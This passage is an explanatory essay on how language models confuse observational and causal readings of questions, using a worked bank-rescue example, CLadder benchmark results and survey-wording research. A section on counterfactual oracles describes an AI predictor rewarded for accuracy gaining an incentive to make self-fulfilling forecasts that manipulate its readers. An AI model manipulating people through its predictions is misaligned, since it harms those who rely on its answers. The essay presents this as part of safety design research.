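Vivalt's questions ruled out the observational reading because each one asked for the effect of a named treatment relative to a control group and included the study's plan. The models could therefore have learned to estimate effects very well and still make the grocery-store mistake when a prompt only mentions a price. Vivalt did not test prompts that left out the design, and Gui and Toubia's tests stop at GPT-4.1, so neither study shows how often the newest models make this mistake.

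### When the question includes the causal graph

Researchers can test whether a model understands the difference between the two readings by stating the causal structure outright and changing only the kind of question. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a benchmark of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions, each accompanied by a description of a small causal graph and some probabilities. Vamosi and Forkert (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, illustrate the three layers of Pearl's hierarchy with coffee and exams. The observational question is whether coffee drinking and test scores go together, and the interventional one is whether scores will improve "if students are made to drink coffee". The counterfactual question is whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have had a lower score if he had not.

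According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a model answering these questions has to extract the causal concepts from the text and then apply causal inference to calculate the answer. It can fail at either step. In the bank example, a model that answered 31.2% when asked about an imposed rescue would have misread the question, even though its calculation was correct. A model that set up the weighted average of 40% and 1% but got the sum wrong would have made only an arithmetic error. Scoring only the final yes or no doesn't show which kind of mistake the model made.

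According to Vamosi and Forkert, GPT-4 scored 70.4% on the original benchmark when it reasoned step by step, and 62.1% on the third kind of question. They also tested two reasoning models small enough to run on their own hardware. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0% and Qwen3 scored 84.2%. Letting the two models debate raised these scores to 87.5% and 89.4%.

In one debate between language models, DeepSeek-R1 mistook a causal question for one about correlation. Talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and among admitted students the two have a correlation of −0.66. The models were asked whether talent affects effort. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was substantial. Qwen3 objected that the causal graph has no path from talent to effort, and that admission creates the correlation because a less talented student must have worked harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1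 then changed its answer to no, which follows from the graph without any calculation.

Newer reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these scores show causal reasoning. CLadder generates its questions from templates whose patterns can give away the answer. Many questions about the effect of an action give the outcome's probability without the action and then with it, and ask whether the action makes the outcome more likely. A model can answer nearly all of these by checking which of the first two numbers is larger.

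This is a serious flaw for telling the two readings apart, because that comparison is the observational one, which misled the finance ministry about rescues. A model could read all those causal questions observationally and still score well.

Clarke and colleagues found that a random forest, a statistical method with no understanding of language, scored 87% on CLadder after training on superficial features of the questions. When they deleted the description of the causal graph and the background conditions from the prompts, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. With all the probabilities deleted, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some of that success could be legitimate, since questions like the one about talent and effort need only the graph. But when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 went from always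 answering it correctly to almost never doing so.

Clarke and colleagues think the models have probably seen CLadder questions in training, because copies of the benchmark are widespread online. Four smaller models that had probably not seen it scored between 52% and 64%, but exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 examples. They also cite a report that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, produced CLadder-style text without anyone asking for it.

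Familiar variable names also seem to affect how well models answer. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the names of CLadder's variables with neutral labels and tested five models. Accuracy on interventional questions fell in all five, by 7.6 points on average, while accuracy on observational questions hardly changed. This suggests that the models had partly relied on what they knew about smoking or coffee. But small models did poorly even with the original wording. Qwen2.5-7B got 62% of the interventional questions right and 49% of the observational ones, about what guessing would achieve. The test therefore provides little evidence about models that can do the task.

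CLadder also always provides enough information for an answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder therefore never tests whether a model notices when the evidence does not justify a causal conclusion. The paper proposes testing this with requests for advice that supply only observational data, which is all the finance ministry has when it has only the regulator's record.

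### "If it did" and "if it had"

Questions about what would have happened in a past case are harder than questions about what an action will do, for reasons unrelated to language. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that the first kind needs stronger assumptions about individual cases. In the bank example, a bank picked at random has an 87.3% chance of surviving if the regulator rescues it. Working out how many of the 486 banks that failed without a rescue would have survived with one requires those stronger assumptions.

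The four failure rates don't determine how many of the 486 banks that failed without a rescue would have been saved by one. Of these banks, 360 were weak and 126 were sound. Weak banks fail 60% of the time without a rescue and 40% of the time with one, but the rates don't show whether the banks that would fail with a rescue would also fail without one. If a rescue never ruins a bank that would otherwise have survived, they all would, and a rescue would have saved a third of the weak banks (120) and half of the sound ones (63), for a total of 183. If no bank would fail both with and without a rescue, a rescue would have saved all 486. Choosing between these answers requires a further assumption, even if every interventional probability is known.

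On CLadder, the models scored lower on these questions than on the benchmark as a whole. DeepSeek-R1 got 67.9% of them right and Qwen3 71.5%, and debate raised both to about 80%. Clarke and colleagues tested several leading models on CounterBench, a newer benchmark of such questions with abstract variable names, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than random guessing. The random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%.

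It is strange that models that reason well elsewhere score exactly at chance on short yes-or-no problems. They may be unable to do these calculations without familiar cues, as Clarke and colleagues' argument implies, or they may interpret the questions in a different sense from the one used in the answer key. Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to read the models' working to see which quantity they tried to calculate.

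## Can a question be worded so that a predictive model gives the interventional answer?

Wording can settle which probability a question calls for. Suppose a predictor knows everything about the bank example except the condition of the bank in question. It knows that 30% of banks are weak, how often each kind fails with and without a rescue, and how the regulator chooses. Small changes to the question then move the correct answer from 4.4% to 46.9%:

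| How likely is the bank to fail... | Answer | Answer for the opposite decision | Effect of a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the regulator rescues it? | 31.2% | 7.0% | not shown (different banks) |
| if a coin toss orders a rescue? | 12.7% | 19.4% | −6.7 points |
| if the regulator rescues it and its file shows that it is weak? | 40.0% | 60.0% | −20.0 points |
| if somebody rescues it, but the regulator would have left it alone? | 4.4% | 7.0% | −2.7 points |
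| if the regulator had not rescued it, when in fact it did? | 46.9% | 31.2% | −15.7 points |

Every row after the first gives a causal comparison, because both answers in the row concern the same banks. The coin picks from all 10,000. The 4.4% concerns the 6,900 banks that the regulator leaves alone, and the 46.9% concerns the 3,100 it rescues. The coin-toss answer combines the failure rates of the two groups when both get a rescue:

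0.31 × 31.2% + 0.69 × 4.4% = 12.7%

A ministry that wants to abolish rescues should ask about the banks that now get them, and compare 46.9% with 31.2%. A ministry that wants to extend rescues to every bank should ask about the banks that don't get them now, and compare 4.4% with 7.0%. The coin-toss question would give a correct causal figure, but not for the group of banks that either ministry's policy would affect.

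A model that has only the public records may be unable to calculate the causal figures even when the question is clearly worded, because the wording does not supply the missing information.

### Indicative and subjunctive questions

In 1970 the philosopher Ernest Adams contrasted two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, since somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if another assassin was ready. We judge the first sentence by adding the condition to what we already know, including that Kennedy died. For the second, we change what Oswald did, keep the earlier history and work out what would have followed.

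This is close to the difference between the observational and interventional readings, and Gibbard and Harper built their causal theory of choice on subjunctive conditionals. One might therefore hope to get the interventional answer by asking, "If the regulator were to rescue this bank, how likely would it be to fail?"

That wording is a weak signal. English speakers often make causal claims in the indicative ("if we cut the price, we will sell more"), and they use "were to" mainly to suggest that something is unlikely. Subjunctive sentences can also draw conclusions about earlier conditions, as in the natural-sounding "If the regulator had rescued that bank, its books would have had to be terrible." David Lewis called this backtracking and excluded it when he defined causal dependence, but people do reason this way, and a model trained on their writing may too.

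A subjunctive about the past also changes which group the question covers. "If the regulator had not rescued this bank" refers to a bank that was rescued, so the answer is 46.9%, not the 19.4% for a bank in general.

Careful phrasing in the answer does not help much either. *Hedges, mottes, and baileys* reports an experiment in which people read summaries of nonexperimental research, worded either in plain causal language or in ambiguous statistical language. Those who read the ambiguous wording rated the studies' design and analysis more highly than those who read the causal wording, and thought policy recommendations were as well supported or better. A ministry that reads "rescues are associated with failure" may well ban rescues, even though the association does not show that rescues cause failure.

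### Stating what caused the decision

A decision is not evidence about the bank's condition if its cause is unrelated to that condition, and a question can state such a cause. Political scientists have tested such wording on people, who, like predictive models, draw conclusions from what a question mentions.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support using force against it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers wanted to measure the effect of democracy alone. But compared with the others, respondents who read that it was a democracy thought that ten years earlier it had been richer, more Christian, more white and more likely to be an American ally. All ten of the background beliefs the researchers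 measured differed between the two groups in the direction one would expect from real democracies.

Some respondents were also told that the situation was general and not about any country in the news, but their beliefs shifted just as much. This is further reason to doubt that a hypothetical tone is enough, although the experiment did not vary the grammar.

Another version made it a matter of chance whether the country was a democracy. Respondents read that an officer had shot at the president of a fragile democracy. Some were told that the bullet hit his head, he died and the army took over, and others that it hit his shoulder and the democracy survived. Background beliefs differed much less between these two groups than between the groups in the other versions. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, so the simpler wordings had led to the right conclusion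 in this case.

Stating that something happened by chance doesn't always stop people from drawing other conclusions from it. In another test, a company offered subsidized childcare, and the question was whether employees would accept a demanding promotion. When a lottery decided who got the childcare, winners and losers still differed somewhat in their beliefs about the company. Dafoe and colleagues suggest this may be because the story didn't give the odds. Winners may have assumed there were many places, and losers may have assumed the lottery was a publicity stunt.

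The same applies to the bank question. If a model assumes that the regulator would toss coins only for banks in trouble, the correct answer to "if a coin toss orders a rescue" is 40%, because every bank in the toss is weak. A better question would state that the toss includes all banks, sound or weak, and that each has the same chance of a rescue.

Even then, the premise is strange, because regulators do not decide bank rescues by coin toss. A model may infer something from the coin toss, perhaps that the government has collapsed or that the story is a satire. It may also ignore the coin toss and answer as if the regulator had chosen. A more ordinary accident may be easier to accept, such as a clerk sending the money to the wrong bank or a court ordering a rescue on a technicality. Dafoe and colleagues used a similar device for a military dispute, in which a Chinese and an American aircraft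 either collide or narrowly miss each other.

Including an accidental cause also narrows the question. Respondents thought the story of the wounded president was more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe, so their answers concern democracy in that kind of country. The cause can have its own effects too, such as sympathy for a leader who survives a shooting. The researchers checked for this with a story in which the target was a dictator and his death led to democracy, and found a similar effect.

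If the question describes a bank rescue as an accident, the answer may omit an effect that the ministry should count. Nobody would infer anything about a bank from a clerk's mistake, so the answer would leave out any harm that a real rescue does by alarming depositors.

### Writing the decider's information into the question

A question can also include the facts on which the decision rests. If the prompt states that the regulator's file shows the bank is weak, the observational and interventional readings agree, as they do for an oracle that has seen the books. The question then describes something that really happens, with no need to imagine a decision made by coin flip. This works well for the regulator, which can copy the file into the prompt, but not for a ministry that has never seen the file.

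Dafoe and colleagues tested a partial version of this by adding details about the country's trade, alliances and military strength. Respondents' beliefs about trade and alliances then differed less between the two groups, as did related beliefs about investment and joint military exercises. Their beliefs about the country's region, wealth, religion, race and oil still differed widely. In another study, naming the country as Iran reduced these differences but did not eliminate them. A question that names a real bank would probably have the same limitation, since the rescue can still be evidence about anything the model hasn't learned about that bank.

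Adding details to the question can move the observational answer further from the interventional one. Suppose half of the regulator's records come from years when money was short, and it rescued 70% of weak banks and 1% of sound ones. In the other years it rescued 90% and 19%, so the overall rates are still 80% and 10%. The budget has no effect on whether a given bank fails. But if the question mentions that money is short, the observational answers become 38.7% with a rescue and 8.7% without, a gap of 30.1 points, compared with 24.2 when the question doesn't mention the budget. The gap widens because a regulator that can afford only a few rescues chooses more strictly, so a rescue is stronger evidence that the bank was weak. In the other years the gap is 22.2 points. The average of the two gaps, 26.1, is further from the true effect than 24.2 is.

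Dafoe and colleagues give a similar example. If the nuclear story were set in the Middle East, the word "democracy" would be stronger evidence of the country's religion, because democracy and religion are more closely correlated there than in the world as a whole. A long list of details may also describe something that never occurs, such as a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal trials.

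The details worth adding are therefore the ones the decider used. An outsider may not know them, and even the decider may be unable to put a hunch about the managers into words.

### Asking what a trial would find

The answer to "In a randomized trial of bank rescues, what share of the rescued banks would fail?" is 12.7%, if the trial draws from all banks. A trial assigns rescues at random, as the coin toss does, but models' training data contain many reports of trials and few of regulators tossing coins. A trial also needs a plan that defines the action, the comparison group, the outcome and the length of follow-up, and writing one removes other ambiguities. The newest models that Vivalt tested forecast effects of about the right size when they had such plans.

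But a trial's result depends on who takes part. If only banks that applied for help entered the trial, and 60% of them were weak, the trial would find failure rates of 24.4% with a rescue and 36.8% without. Funders also favor promising treatments, and journals may prefer striking results, so the answer to "what did the published trial find?" may be a larger effect than the answer to "what would a trial find if a lottery chose which treatments to test?"

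Running a trial on a model is different from asking the model about a trial. In the usual procedure, as *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes it, the researcher instructs a model to adopt a person's characteristics and then has it respond to one of two conditions. The researcher may assign the conditions at random, but the prompt doesn't include that fact, as in Gui and Toubia's first test.

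Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that trials on simulated people are really observational studies. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks with one of two health coaches. The model may write him as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. The two conversations then involve different men, so a difference in their satisfaction may come from the men rather than the coaches.

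### How economists ask about interest rates

Economists faced the same problem with forecasts and solved it by having the questioner name the cause. Central banks often want to know what would happen to the economy if interest rates followed a certain path. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018; journal version 2021) compares two ways to ask this. One is what output and inflation are likely to do, given that the Federal Reserve's interest rate falls to 1% and stays there for two years. The other is what they are likely to do if monetary policy shocks, meaning departures from the Fed's usual response to the economy, cause the same path.

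In a forecast made at the end of 2019, growth and inflation came out below the ordinary forecast for the first question and above it for the second. Most changes in the Fed's rate are responses to the economy, so the most likely reason for a low rate is a weak economy. Economists call a low-rate announcement "Delphic" if it reveals what the Fed expects and "Odyssean" if it commits the Fed to a policy.

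A simplified version shows how the answers arise. Suppose four fifths of the variance in interest rates comes from changes in demand and one fifth from policy shocks. If weak demand causes a one-point cut, growth is one point lower than usual. If a policy shock causes it, growth is half a point higher. A forecaster who hears only that the rate has fallen by one point should attribute 0.8 of it to demand and 0.2 to policy, so the expected change in growth is

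0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+0.5) = −0.7 points

The unexplained cut therefore gives a blend of the other two answers. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues found the same order in their forecasts. When they let only non-policy shocks drive the rate down, growth and inflation were even lower than when they left the cause open.

Naming the cause requires extra assumptions. The model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each economic series from the recent past of all of them. Its prediction errors are mixtures of shocks, and many ways of separating the mixture fit the data equally well. The shocks must be separated to answer the second question, but not the first. The assumptions used to separate them include, for example, that a policy tightening lowers output and inflation at first, and that a policy shock contributed more than any other to the unexpected rise in rates in late 1979.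 Several separations still satisfy these assumptions, which makes the causal forecast less certain. The ordinary forecast gave a 5% chance of growth below −1.2% a year ahead. In the policy scenario, the 5% threshold was −2.0%, even though the typical outcome was better.

They also measure how strange a scenario is by comparing the shocks it requires with the usual ones and expressing the difference as a biased coin. A score of 0.5, a fair coin, means the scenario needs nothing unusual, and a score near 1 means it needs something extraordinary. The policy scenario scored 0.83, which they call unlikely but not completely implausible. A very strange policy might lead people to change their behavior, and equations based on the past might no longer hold. The coin-toss question about banks has the same weakness, and a language model's answer comes with no such score.

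### Actions that come in several versions

Saying what caused a decision doesn't specify the action taken. Suppose a weak bank fails 50% of the time after a rescue by loan and 30% of the time after a state takeover, and the regulator uses each half the time. The 40% failure rate for rescued weak banks is then an average over two actions. If the regulator makes a loan because of a coin toss, the chance that a bank fails is 15.7%. If it takes over the bank because of a coin toss, the chance is 9.7%. The earlier answer of 12.7% is correct only if loans and takeovers are equally common.

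Because of this problem, epidemiologists have long argued about questions such as "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" On his Harvard web page, Miguel Hernán lists it among the questions that people take for granted but that are not good scientific questions. *Does water kill?* (Hernán, 2016) discusses consistency, the condition behind this objection, and its implications for practical decisions. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, which criticizes his approach, Hernán and his colleague Taubman call a body mass index of 20 "too vague a concept" because people can reach it by exercise or liposuction, with different effects on their risk of death.

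The critics object that Hernán's demand would stop epidemiologists from counting obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol as causes. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors’ Reply to* VanderWeele and colleagues, add that nobody has made clear what a "well defined" intervention is. The critics have a point about science, since it was useful to learn that obesity is dangerous before anyone knew how to reduce it. But the demand is easier to accept for somebody choosing an action. A ministry cannot order "a rescue" without choosing a kind, so it loses nothing by naming the kind in the question.

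*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that changing a variable in a prompt requires choosing words for the change. A researcher who changes a patient's gender can write "patient gender: female" or switch the pronouns, and the model may respond to the wording as well as to the gender. Likewise, if a coin-toss question gets a different answer from an ordinary one, incidental wording may be the reason. Asking each question in several paraphrases shows how much the answers vary when the meaning stays the same.

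Writing do(rescue) in the prompt would specify the intended quantity for a model that has learned the notation, but it doesn't guarantee an interventional answer. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) treats "Assume mastery of", followed by a mathematical concept, as a do-operation, but acknowledges that the model's answers may not match those under an ideal intervention. The instruction may also directly evoke a second concept, in which case the measured effect mixes the two. Similarly, "assume a rescue" might evoke a banking crisis.

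### When the answer affects the outcome

If a widely trusted model predicts that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. Rewarding a model for accurate predictions therefore gives it an incentive to make self-fulfilling ones. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to avoid this. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone (an "erasure") and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

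If I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer, the reward could be

I × [−(F − o)²]

The best answer is then the average value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. The answer cannot affect F in those cases, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the prediction. A company with a fixed profit of 6 makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for the ones that people read. An oracle optimized for accurate public predictions would predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

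*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the idea as a causal graph with two copies of the world, one in which people read the oracle's answer and one in which nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the other copy.

This design intervenes on whether anyone reads the answer, but not on the action the question is about. If someone asks a counterfactual oracle how likely a bank is to fail if the regulator rescues it, the correct answer is still 31.2%, because the regulator keeps reading the books after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the related point that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

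For the banks, a coin toss after each erasure could decide whether the bank gets a rescue. The system would then score the oracle's forecast for the action the coin chose, and the oracle would do best to give 12.7% and 19.4%. If erasures happened once in 100 cases, the regulator would keep control of the other 99. Actually tossing the coin also deals with a problem that affects every hypothetical wording. If a question is about a coin toss that never happens, there is no result to score the answer against.

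The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do. If it predicts that a bank will fail and the government saves the bank because of this useful warning, the prediction may look like a mistake even though it was right about what would have happened otherwise. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is erased, because the first may then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

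*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the system uses for planning. This avoids losing any real answers, but the prediction is never tested against a real erasure, so its accuracy depends on that model.

### Checking with facts fixed before the decision

A user can test which reading a model has adopted by asking about something that the decision cannot have changed. A rescue today does not affect whether the bank was weak last month. On the interventional reading, the chance that it was weak must therefore be the same whether the question mentions a rescue or a refusal:

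| Wording | Chance the bank was weak, if it gets a rescue | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator decides | 77.4% | 8.7% |
| A coin toss decides | 30% | 30% |
| The file shows that the bank is weak | 100% | 100% |
| The regulator would have left the bank alone | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| The regulator did rescue the bank, or would have | 77.4% | 77.4% |

The percentages may differ between wordings, since the wordings concern different banks, but they should be the same within a row. If the model's estimate of past weakness in the coin-toss question is higher when the toss results in a rescue, the model has treated the rescue as evidence of that weakness.

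Dafoe and colleagues used this method when they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. Lin and colleagues applied it to language models. They simulated people who answered political survey questions after reading a leading statement, and people who discussed a book or film with an assistant that either praised or disparaged it. They then asked about facts that neither the statement nor the conversation could change, such as the person's race, citizenship or political party. To measure the shift, they added the differences in probability across all possible answers and halved the sum. In the first row of the table, this gives (68.7 + 68.7) / 2 = 68.7 points.

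All the models shifted substantially in the survey test, but with films the two smallest and oldest models hardly shifted. Lin and colleagues think this is because those models are worse at inferring unstated facts. That would mean better models are more prone to the problem, though two models are not much evidence for it.

They also tried to correct the simulations by adding facts about each person and keeping those facts the same in both conditions. In several models, general facts such as region, income and education at first increased the shift in the survey test, and facts chosen for their relevance to the topic then reduced it. The estimated effects changed during the first few rounds and then stabilized. In the conversations, one model's shifts barely improved.

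Their method of choosing the facts could distort the population. They asked the model for facts after each condition and drew equally from the two sets of answers. For the banks, this would make 43% of them weak, halfway between 77.4% and 8.7%, and give failure rates of 17.8% with a rescue and 27.0% without. The direction of the effect is right, but the failure rates are for a population with too many weak banks. Asking whether the bank is weak before mentioning any decision would avoid this, since 30% of the banks should then be weak.

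A small shift can also be due to chance. If a model gives 30 answers under each decision and the true share is 30% both times, the two observed shares will differ by about nine percentage points on average. A user who wants to detect a smaller shift needs more answers.

The absence of a shift doesn't prove much either. With some models in the book test, facts such as race and party moved little, yet the estimated effect kept changing as Lin and colleagues added details, so those facts were poor indicators of what had shifted. Refusals can also hide a shift, because a model that declines to state a person's race gives the same non-answer in both conditions. For a bank, the most useful facts to ask about are those that drove the regulator's choice, such as the bank's bad loans last month. Even if a model gets these right, it may still repeat 31.2% from memory when asked about failure, because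 Lin and colleagues' method asks about the facts and about failure in separate conversations.
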